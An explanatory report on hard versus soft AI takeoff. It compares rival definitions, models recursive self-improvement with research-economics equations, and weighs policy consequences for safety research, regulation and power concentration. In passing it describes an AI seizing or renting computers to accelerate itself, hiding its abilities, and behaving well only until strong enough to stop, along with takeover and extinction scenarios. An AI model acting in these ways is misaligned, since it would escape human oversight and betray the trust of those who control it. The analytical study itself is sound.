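# Hard or Soft AI Takeoff: The Evidence and Why It Matters for Policy

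## What hard and soft takeoff mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff would take days to months, too fast for governments and companies to respond while it happens. A soft takeoff would take years or decades, leaving time to watch and adjust. Many writers say "fast" and "slow" instead, and "FOOM" is a nickname for a hard takeoff.

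People have argued about AI takeoff since at least 2008, often while meaning different things by it. LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, defines a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months and ends when the AI is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI going from having little influence in the world to having overwhelming influence, and acknowledges that the criteria for when this has happened are ambiguous.

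### The competing definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson that year. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours. He meant that one system would pull far ahead of everything else and quickly make advances that would take humans decades.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that human brains have stayed roughly the same while people used them to improve technology. An AI that rewrites its own thinking methods also gets better at making further improvements, much as an investment in bonds grows faster when its owner reinvests the interest. Yudkowsky thought that such a process would either peter out or explode. It would proceed at a pace humans could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a condition he called the "soft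 takeoff keyhole".

A reader replied that Yudkowsky had disclaimed any quantitative prediction, so he could hardly rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that he could judge the range of conditions for such a takeoff to be narrow without predicting the exact course of AI progress. Another reader pointed out that the growth rate in his compound-interest equation can take any value, with no natural line between fast and slow. That is correct, so the speed has to be measured and can't be derived from the equation alone.

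Hanson mainly disputed the claim that takeoff would be local. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the rival meanings, he expected no single project to outstrip the rest of the world, and saw AI as an input to the whole economy, like electricity. It is misleading to class his view as "slow", as people often do. In a 2008 essay quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), he projected that the world economy, then doubling about every 15 years, would soon double in somewhere between a week and a month.

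In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between a roughly human-level system and one that vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellect. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A three-month takeoff is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 based on world output, which requires no judgement about intelligence. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one means 100 percent. A slow takeoff would therefore include a period of very fast growth before growth became extreme.

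World output is an awkward measure of takeoff speed, though. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years while remaining a tiny share of the economy, then suddenly overtake the rest. A reply to it considers two cases of smooth growth in which AI output simply adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI output equals human output. The economy has already doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. No four-year doubling has come first, so the takeoff is fast. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* goes further and calls economic growth overrated as a measure of both AI timelines and takeoff speed.

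### Speed, continuity, concentration and timing

These definitions mix four questions that can have independent answers: how long the transition lasts, whether progress follows its earlier trend, whether one project pulls ahead of the others, and how soon the transition begins.

How fast a takeoff seems depends heavily on which events mark its start and end. In the comments on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a LessWrong post, one reader wanted to measure from the first AI that is transformatively useful to the first that is generally superhuman. Another cared about the time between senior officials realizing what is coming and the existence of AI systems that could take over the world, since that is when governments could act. The second reader also remarked that some people use "slow" to mean more than ten years and others to mean more than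 six months. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring the transition by how much useful safety work people can do during it instead of by calendar time, because good AI tools could let them do a great deal in a few days.

Progress is continuous if it follows its earlier trend, even a steep one, and discontinuous if it jumps far ahead of it. Katja Grace, a researcher who studied such jumps, measured their size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. Choosing the trend is difficult. For example, someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated progress in the nineteenth.

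AI progress can be continuous and still very fast. Suppose, as an invented example, that a capability score keeps doubling, that the first doubling takes two years, and that each later one takes four-fifths as long as the one before. If AI reaches human level after ten doublings, it gets there in about nine years. Another ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take it far beyond human level in about one more year.

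| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 2.0 years |
| 5th | 9.8 months | 6.7 years |
| 10th (human level) | 3.2 months | 8.9 years |
| 15th | 1.1 months | 9.6 years |
| 20th (far beyond) | about 10 days | 9.9 years |

The climb to human level takes almost nine years and the takeoff eleven and a half months, with no jump anywhere on the curve. An observer who had worked out the four-fifths rule in year five could have predicted when the takeoff would start and end. One who assumed each doubling would still take two years would have expected the takeoff to last twenty years. In its textbook, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calls this a fast continuous takeoff, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

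The smooth curve also doesn't show who owns the technology. One company could make all the progress alone, or dozens could make the same progress within weeks of each other. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought this was the most concrete difference between the camps, and preferred the terms "concentrated" and "distributed" to "hard" and "soft". Speed and concentration are related, though, because a rival three months behind is close in a ten-year takeoff but too late to catch up in a two-week one.

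Moving the whole curve forty years later delays takeoff but doesn't change how long it lasts or how smooth it is. Another comment gives a less artificial example. Suppose the first transformative AI needs a training run of 3 × 10^33 computing operations, and superintelligence needs 10^34. Both might be decades away and still arrive a year apart, because the run for superintelligence is only about three times as large.

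This explains the complaint in the post's title. Christiano's readers usually use "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one, which may well come sooner and finish faster than a sharp one. If moderately capable AI is useful for AI research, later systems will arrive earlier, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI gives researchers little help until near the end. One commenter recalled Christiano comparing his slow takeoff to the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would compress 150 years into eighteen months. Another thought he had five to ten years in mind. Both estimates are much shorter than the several decades a minister might picture on hearing "slow".

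Mixed cases are also possible. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes AI transforming the world gradually until some system crosses a threshold in general ability, after which change becomes very fast. On that view, Christiano could be right about the years before the threshold and Yudkowsky about the weeks after it.

### The feedback loop from AI to AI research

Most arguments for a hard takeoff depend on a loop in which researchers find a better way to train AI, the same chips then produce a more capable model, and that model helps to find the next improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces the matter to how much a one-unit increase in models' capability adds to the capability of the next generation. More capable AI helpers raise that amount, while bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas lower it.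 A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits progress however much the other inputs grow.

The loop can run through software or hardware. Software progress raises algorithmic efficiency, so reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Hardware progress means better chips or more of them, which requires manufacturing and power. A takeoff that depended on new factories would probably be slower, and signs of it would appear earlier in the economy. A software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms alone on a fixed stock of chips, would not have to wait for factories. Yudkowsky also described how an AI that was improving only slowly might speed up without new chips, by seizing or renting a large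 number of existing computers.

The returns to software research, written *r*, are the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that come from one doubling of cumulative research effort. If doubling all the research ever done quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2. If it raises efficiency by only about 40 percent, *r* is one half. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, which then completes the next doubling faster than the last if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. If the invented score above measured algorithmic efficiency under these conditions, its four-fifths rule would correspond to an *r* of about 1.5.

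An *r* above 1 can still mean years of waiting, because the early doublings may be long, and returns can fall along the way and end the acceleration. Progress can also speed up for a while with an *r* below 1 if people and chips keep arriving from outside. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that progress in research generally can accelerate by the calendar even when each improvement demands more work than the last, because more contributors work in parallel and share what they find. Self-sustaining acceleration is the narrower case in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs.

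### "Recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion"

In a note, researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, identify three uses of "recursive self-improvement". Some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development, others only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to AI that develops its successor with no human help. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, whom Cunningham quotes, has used the term in both a "maximalist" sense, where an AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, where AI labs become steadily more productive. *From Grind to Grasp* adds the stricter condition that the gains must continue across a sequence of systems, each making a comparable improvement with less work or a larger one with the same resources.

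Writers also disagree about the "self" in "recursive self-improvement". Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Yudkowsky used the term in 2008 to mean one AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, which differs from AI researchers building new models. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls these the "hard" and "easy" versions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had already argued that an AI able to write a better AI can do so whether or not it calls the result "itself". The distinction probably matters for takeoff speed mainly because it affects how long each round of improvement takes. Training a new model from scratch takes time that a rewrite in place might not.

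From here on, recursive self-improvement broadly means AI contributing to the making of better AI, and this report specifies how strong and autonomous the loop is where that matters. An intelligence explosion means years of AI progress compressed into months or less because AI does the AI research. Cunningham and colleagues, like some other economists, use that term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses it more loosely, for decades of scientific and technological development compressed into years or months.

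### What would count as seeing one

| Definition | What an observer would have to see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | One system pulls far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours | Companies may keep their best systems private |
| Hanson's economy-wide takeoff | World output doubles within months or less, with no one project far ahead | Output figures arrive late |
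| Bostrom's three classes | A date for rough human level and a date for vast superiority to all humanity | AI passes people at different skills in different years |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | World output doubles over four full years, and only later within one | AI may matter greatly before it moves output |
| Christiano's fast takeoff | World output doubles within a year, with no earlier four-year doubling | The verdict comes only after the event |
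| Continuous takeoff | Capability measures stay close to their earlier trend throughout | Observers must agree on the measure and the trend |

Christiano's test is the only one here that official statistics could settle. They could show a "slow" takeoff early, because a completed four-year doubling would be visible before any one-year doubling began. The start date in Bostrom's definition may never be clear. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes Tobias Baumann's proposal to drop such thresholds and track the share of world economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for. Observers could follow that share from year to year without deciding when AI had become "human-level", but they would still have to decide which activity to credit to the AI.

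## Which decisions depend on the speed of takeoff

Takeoff speed matters for policy because it determines how much people can learn, and how often they can correct a mistake, between the first clear warning and the arrival of AI too powerful to control. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano explained why he cared about the question. He expected weaker AI to transform the world well before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can, because a worse version of AGI would be easier to build and have almost as large an impact. Any plan for AGI would therefore have to work in a world already in upheaval. He thought people who expected a hard takeoff were planning for a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on everyone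 else.

Scott Alexander described the practical differences between soft and hard takeoffs in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In a soft takeoff, people see the danger coming. They can test systems slightly below human level and win governments over, and they don't need to get every detail right beforehand. But the usual competition between states and companies shapes the outcome, and nobody is in charge. In a hard takeoff, there is little warning, and researchers must already have finished the theory of alignment (making AI pursue what its makers intend) without any trial and error. However, whoever has the first such AI controls the whole process and can skip lobbying governments. Alexander concluded that the slower a takeoff someone expects, the less they should work on perfecting technical details and the more on the capacity to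 steer governments and companies.

A soft takeoff isn't necessarily safe. Alexander ended with the view of a LessWrong user, Raemon, that a gradual takeoff could be more frightening than a sudden one. Raemon thought partial upheavals could ruin any careful plan, and fairly unsophisticated AI systems might kill everyone before a self-improving one existed. Even if people dealt with those systems, they would still need a plan for self-improving ones.

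### Whether the dispute over AI risk is really about speed

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that takeoff speed now explains most of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. A decade ago, people argued over whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Today even many people who don't worry about extinction expect AGI within ten years, so the expected date no longer distinguishes them from people who do worry.

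Cotra proposes a different yardstick. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She would measure the speed of takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then make in each calendar year. On the hard-takeoff view, AI first improves itself for some months with little visible effect on physical technology, then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. On the soft view, machines must also take over the physical work of making chips to complete the feedback loop of AI improving AI. That takes longer, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or just not to slow down.

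Several policy disputes depend on the speed of takeoff. A country with a six-month lead in AI could dominate other countries if AI could do centuries of weapons development in that time, but probably couldn't otherwise. Misaligned AI could more easily cause extinction if it could quickly invent the means to kill everyone and survive without human help.

Cotra offers this as a suspicion, without survey evidence. It probably explains much of the dispute but not all of it, because two people who both expect a six-month takeoff may still disagree about how hard AI is to align. A joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, gives her some support. *AI as Normal Technology*, written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. The scenario *AI 2027*,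 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, predicts rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research. In the joint article, the two groups agree about the next few years and that alignment is unsolved, but disagree about whether automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion or stall for lack of things like real-world data.

### Safety research: theory first, or trial and error

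OpenAI has explicitly tied its safety method to the speed of takeoff. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to regard the arrival of AGI as a sudden jump. On that view, it could only practise for that moment and treat existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, so it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one while people are using it.

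OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is OpenAI's own account, but it shows that trial and error requires a first failure that people can survive and enough time to study it before a more capable system arrives.

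OpenAI's argument depends on progress being slow as well as continuous. In the invented example from the previous section, capability followed a smooth curve, yet its twentieth doubling took ten days. No company could release a system, observe it and repair its faults at that pace. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls OpenAI's messaging about the expected pace confusing and objects that its plan relies on unproven assumptions. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the post encouraged the company to release models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A belief about takeoff speed can therefore affect whether developers have to show that a model is safe before releasing it or critics have to show that it is dangerous.

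Takeoff speed also affects who will do alignment research. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that before a hard takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the few people already worried about it will do most of the work. Before a soft takeoff, weaker systems will misbehave in similar ways first, and industry will put many people on the problem. Early researchers should then try to predict what this larger group will neglect. Shlegeris came to think companies would adopt simple versions of several well-known proposals anyway, such as using existing AI systems to help evaluate new ones.

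Some safety work is worth doing at either speed. In Asterisk, both groups wanted more alignment research and controls that would work on a misaligned system. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the large AI companies increasingly plan to have AI do part of the safety work. How far they can trust its results matters whether takeoff is fast or slow.

### Cotton-Barratt and Ord's two conclusions

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord asked what follows if a soft takeoff allows far more safety work than a hard one. Researchers' work might become several times more valuable once they can see what kind of AI they are dealing with. Public concern might also grow to match concern about climate change, and bring perhaps hundreds of times as much work as people had done before. They concluded that people should generally push towards a soft takeoff, and generally aim present safety research at a hard one.

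An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning behind the second conclusion. Suppose researchers complete 10 units of safety work in the hard case and 1,000 in the soft case, and each doubling of the total raises the chance of a good outcome by the same amount. One extra unit then does about a hundred times as much good in the hard case. Even someone who thought a hard takeoff only 10 percent likely should aim their work at that case, since a tenth of 100 is much more than nine-tenths of 1.

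This assumes that work aimed at a hard takeoff can still succeed. If alignment needs at least 500 units of work, going from 10 to 11 achieves nothing, and the extra effort should go towards soft scenarios or towards making them more likely. A commenter on the essay asked whether the argument depended on such assumptions about difficulty. The reply was that these assumptions should make only a modest difference, because nobody has robust arguments about how difficult the problem is. If the work required is equally likely to be 10, 100 or 1,000 units, the 11th unit is about a hundred times more likely to be decisive than the 1,001st. This answers someone who is uncertain about the difficulty, but not someone with good reason to think the problem is too big for a small field to solve in advance. According to the reply, however, such confidence would require a very good understanding of the problem.

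Shlegeris's point about neglected work raises a different problem for Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice. If one early unit of work shows later researchers how to make good use of 50 units they would otherwise have wasted, it is worth about 50 ordinary units in a soft takeoff. With a 10 percent chance of a hard takeoff, its expected value is more than four times that of a unit aimed at the hard case. The advice therefore applies better to research that directly solves a technical problem than to research that guides other people's work.

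They also limited their own advice. Technical researchers can assume a hard takeoff because their work matters most in that case, but people choosing an overall strategy cannot, because their choices affect how likely a hard takeoff is. Their example was AI modelled closely on the brain. Such a system would be harder to understand and control, which is bad in a hard takeoff, but its opacity might also stop it from improving itself quickly, so they suggested that people should perhaps prefer it. They also worried that publicising the power of recursive self-improvement would encourage people to pursue it. That warning has come too late, since both groups say in Asterisk that OpenAI and Anthropic are explicitly planning to automate their own research.

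People also disagree about how to bring about a soft takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out an argument associated with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The argument is that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, and that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, so it is worth giving up time now to gain time later. The problem is that this accepts a sure loss of time in return for a gain that is only forecast.

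### Regulation before or after incidents

A government that expects a soft takeoff can pass modest rules, wait for incidents and then amend the rules. A legislature that needs eighteen months to pass an amendment has time for six during a ten-year takeoff but none during a three-month one. Rules for a hard takeoff therefore have to be in force before it starts, with triggers that let officials act without new legislation. Cunningham and colleagues warn that regulators, democratic procedures and legal frameworks might lag behind a rapid acceleration. They add that political elites might gain a temporary surge of power and use it to capture institutions, which is a reason to be careful about who receives emergency powers.

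The drawback of committing early is that legislators have to guess what form AI will take. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. If change is as gradual as the essay expects, a strict rule written years ahead would mostly be a hindrance.

The speed of takeoff also affects which activities the rules should cover. In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky seriously considers it possible that AI will wipe everyone out before self-driving cars go on general sale, because regulators have to approve the cars while a dangerous system needs no approval. Product rules can do a lot in a soft takeoff, as AI spreads through the economy. In a hard takeoff, most of the change could happen inside a company before it sells anything, so the rules have to cover how companies use their unreleased systems. Independent audits, protection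 for whistleblowers and officials who understand the technology are useful either way.

### Concentration of power and international bargaining

A lead of a few months can be decisive in a hard takeoff. If AI sped up progress twentyfold (an invented rate), a firm's six-month lead over its rival would equal ten years of progress at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues note that small gaps in technical skill between AI companies could turn into large gaps in power.

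Someone who expects a hard takeoff should therefore care most about who controls the leading project and who can overrule them, and should settle both before takeoff begins. In a soft takeoff, competition limits the leading project's power to some extent, and competition law can limit it further. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected developers to license copies of their systems and rivals to catch up. They weren't sure that having many centres of power would be better overall, but it would preserve something closer to the existing balance and make the world less dependent on any single AI, including one that behaved well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so. Secrecy is a danger at either speed. Both groups in Asterisk agreed that rapid gains made in secret could be catastrophic, and that present AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.

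States that expect a soft takeoff can start with a limited agreement, check whether others keep it and punish cheating in the next round. In a hard takeoff there may be no next round, so the agreement and its inspections must be working before it starts. Expecting a hard takeoff also makes any agreement more fragile, because a state that cheated for a few months might win outright, and one that suspected cheating would have reason to sabotage its rival's data centres before it was too late.

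The decision whether to slow AI down may depend most clearly on takeoff speed. Cotra favours slowing it if that would give the world a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before facing that of 2200. If AI only keeps growth at its present rate, a year's delay adds little safety and forgoes a year of benefits. Stability among rivals matters in both cases. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, treats a global security architecture that maintains this stability as a prerequisite for realising AI's benefits.

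### Labour-market adjustment

The speed that matters for workers is how quickly employers adopt AI. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, distinguishes a "capabilities takeoff", in which AI itself improves, from an "impact takeoff", in which its effects grow. A hard takeoff in capabilities could leave most jobs untouched while it lasted, because firms need time to reorganise.

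Retraining and ordinary job changes can absorb many of the effects if they arrive over decades. If they arrive within a year or two, a worker might finish retraining and find that AI can do the new job too. The government would then need to be able to pay income support quickly to many people. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that adjustment costs rise with speed, and mention that some economists argue this about the China Shock, the loss of American manufacturing jobs to a rapid rise in Chinese imports. In Asterisk, both groups thought people whose tasks AI took over could probably move to other tasks until AI matched top humans at learning new work. Unemployment insurance and good records of which tasks employers hand to AI would help at any speed.

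### What better evidence would be worth

Evidence about takeoff speed is worth gathering only if it might change a decision. In the following invented example, a government can prepare early for a hard takeoff or wait, and the table gives its losses in arbitrary units.

| Choice | Loss in a hard takeoff | Loss in a soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 5 |
| Prepare early | 30 | 15 |

Preparing adds 10 units of loss if the takeoff is soft and prevents 70 if it is hard. If *p* is the probability of a hard takeoff, the expected loss is 5 + 95*p* from waiting and 15 + 15*p* from preparing. The two are equal when *p* is 12.5 percent, and the government should prepare if *p* is higher than that.

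Suppose it believes *p* is 20 percent. Waiting then has an expected loss of 24 and preparing has an expected loss of 18, so it prepares. If it knew which takeoff was coming, it would prepare only if the takeoff was hard, and its expected loss would be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 8 units.

Now suppose the government can run a test that is right 70 percent of the time, whichever takeoff is coming. A "hard" result raises the probability of a hard takeoff to about 37 percent, and the government prepares, as it would have without the test. A "soft" result lowers the probability to just under 10 percent, so the government waits. The test reduces the expected loss from 18 to 16.6, so it is worth about 1.4 units, much less than perfect knowledge.

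If the test were right only 60 percent of the time, the government would prepare whatever the result, because a "soft" result would lower the probability only to about 14 percent, which is still above the threshold. The 70 percent test would not change the decision of a government that started at 50 percent either, because a "soft" result would leave it at 30 percent. In this example, the 70 percent test can change the decision only for governments that start between about 6 and 25 percent. Other decisions have different thresholds. Halting the largest training runs costs far more than hiring inspectors, so evidence too weak to change one of these decisions could change the other.

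### Measures that suit both cases, and evidence that comes too late

Alexander concluded that people should prepare for both kinds of takeoff and worry about which is likelier only in the few cases with real trade-offs, because ideas are scarcer than other resources. This advice seems reasonable, since both groups in Asterisk supported a long list of measures, and choosing a measure that lowers the loss in both columns of the table doesn't require a forecast of takeoff speed.

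But their list leaves out most of the choices that would require large sacrifices, such as whether to slow AI down. The groups still disagree about what to rely on once AI becomes superhuman. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect controls other than alignment to fail by then and consider alignment extremely important, while Narayanan and Kapoor think those other controls will help manage the effects. Despite their agreement on so much else, the two groups called for metrics that would show which future was coming, and they are working on some together.

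A more serious problem is that decisive evidence might arrive too late to use. Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find predictions on which they differed. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until sudden death. In the words of the blog Astral Codex Ten, "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each neutron produces 0.999 more and grows without limit if it produces 1.001. By this comparison, a small change in how much each improvement contributes to the next could have an enormous effect. The change would be even harder to foresee if the AI hid its abilities. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, wasn't persuaded by the comparison. He pointed out that AI coding tools had already made AI research a little easier without superintelligence following within days.

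In the invented example, the government would do better to prepare at once than to wait for the result of the 70 percent test if more than one in seven hard takeoffs would begin before that result came. It could also prepare while the test ran and stop after a "soft" result, provided it could recover some of the expense.

Useful evidence may also be available earlier. Physicists can measure how close a chain reaction is to sustaining itself while it is still dying away, and Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar measurement for AI. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining once a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9 percent, and they think the figure is rising. The estimate rests on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported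 a fourfold speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. An error of a few percentage points would be as large as the gap between the estimate and the threshold. To make a better estimate, outsiders would need data on how AI companies divide their research spending, and they have almost none.

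## Theoretical models of self-improving AI research

The idea that AI research could sustain its own acceleration goes back to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist and contemporary of Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion (quoted in *When AI Builds AI*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology).

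Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop runs into a bottleneck, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that is 10 percent better at design. If each further 10 percent improvement is 20 percent harder to find than the last, the successor needs about thirteen months to design the next machine, and that machine needs more than fourteen to design the one after it. Progress keeps slowing even though every machine designs a better one, as Good expected.

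Later writers framed this in terms of quantities. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort applied to improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. An AI that improves itself adds to the optimisation power, so its growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asked what return an AI would get from using its thinking to improve its thinking, and proposed looking for evidence in the history of evolution and technology. Both framings address the right question, but neither optimisation power nor recalcitrance has a unit of measurement.

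### A law of research with two exponents

Economists had a more measurable version already. In 1995, Charles Jones published a model of how research produces technological progress, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Write *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *L* for research effort. The law is then

rate of improvement in *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

up to a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

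growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of efficiency. If λ is one half, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number raises the growth rate by only about 41 percent. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate for a given number of researchers halves each time efficiency doubles.

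With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. To keep growth steady, *L*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, so each doubling of effort goes with λ/β doublings of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, *r*, introduced earlier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growth stable.

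Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If twice the algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* gives

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up as *A* rises if λ > β, or equivalently if *r* > 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows doubling times for λ = 1, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

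| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.19 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 25 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Time for the next ten | 139 years | 10 years | 1.4 years |
| Time for all doublings after that | no limit | no limit | about 6 months |

At *r* = 1.25, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years. Economists call this infinite growth in finite time. No real technology can reach infinity, so the law must fail before that date, but whether it would fail after a tenfold gain or a millionfold one cannot be predicted from the law itself.

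The table also implies that a gradual takeoff could happen under a wider range of conditions than the narrow "soft takeoff keyhole" Yudkowsky described. Growth is exactly steady only if *r* is exactly 1. But with λ = 1 and *r* anywhere between 0.95 and 1.05, the eleventh doubling takes between 0.72 and 1.44 times as long as the first, so progress would look roughly steady over a thousandfold gain in efficiency.

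The timing of a takeoff depends on λ and β separately, not just on *r*. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, *r* is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and an infinite series of doublings takes about 15 times as long as the first, instead of 7.7 times. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, finds that AI software probably improves faster than research effort grows. That would put *r* above 1, but it doesn't settle on its own whether the explosion would take months or decades.

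### When AI does only part of the research

The derivation above assumed that AI had already replaced every researcher and that doubling efficiency doubled the AI workforce. Neither assumption holds for a company where people still choose the experiments and AI writes much of the code. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate algorithmic efficiency from capability (what the resulting model can do).

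They measure each link in the loop from algorithms to capability and back by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. In an invented example, if a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 percent on some scale, and a 1 percent gain in capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.3 percent, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The choice of capability scale doesn't affect this result, because a scale that changed the 2 to a 4 would also change the 0.3 to 0.15.

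Efficiency also affects its own improvement directly, since past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. In the Jones law, the elasticity for that is 1 − β, or 0.2 if β is 0.8. Adding it to the loop through capability gives a total of 0.8, and the total determines which of three things happens while outside inputs stay fixed:

- Below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and the acceleration fizzles out.
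- At exactly 1, growth is exponential, with every doubling taking the same time.
- Above 1, the growth rate itself rises, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

This hypothetical company's total is 0.8, so it is in the first case. If its models improved enough that a 1 percent gain in capability raised the rate of improvement by 0.5 percent, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate.

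In terms of *r*, the same condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that *r* times the percentage that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds to research effort must exceed 1. Under full automation on fixed chips, that percentage is 1, so *r* must exceed 1. If *r* is 1.25, a 1 percent gain in efficiency must add more than 0.8 percent to research effort. Full automation is therefore neither enough for self-sustaining acceleration nor strictly required for it. A company that had automated all its research on fixed chips would still slow down if *r* were 0.8. One with an *r* of 2 could accelerate with people still doing part of the work, provided each 1 percent gain in efficiency added more than 0.5 percent to research effort.

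In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the step from model capability to the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the loop. It is also the step behind the 15 percent threshold mentioned earlier. It depends on what people and AI systems are each good at in research, which is poorly understood. An advantage of the elasticity approach is that researchers could measure the strength of this step without a full theory of it.

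### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

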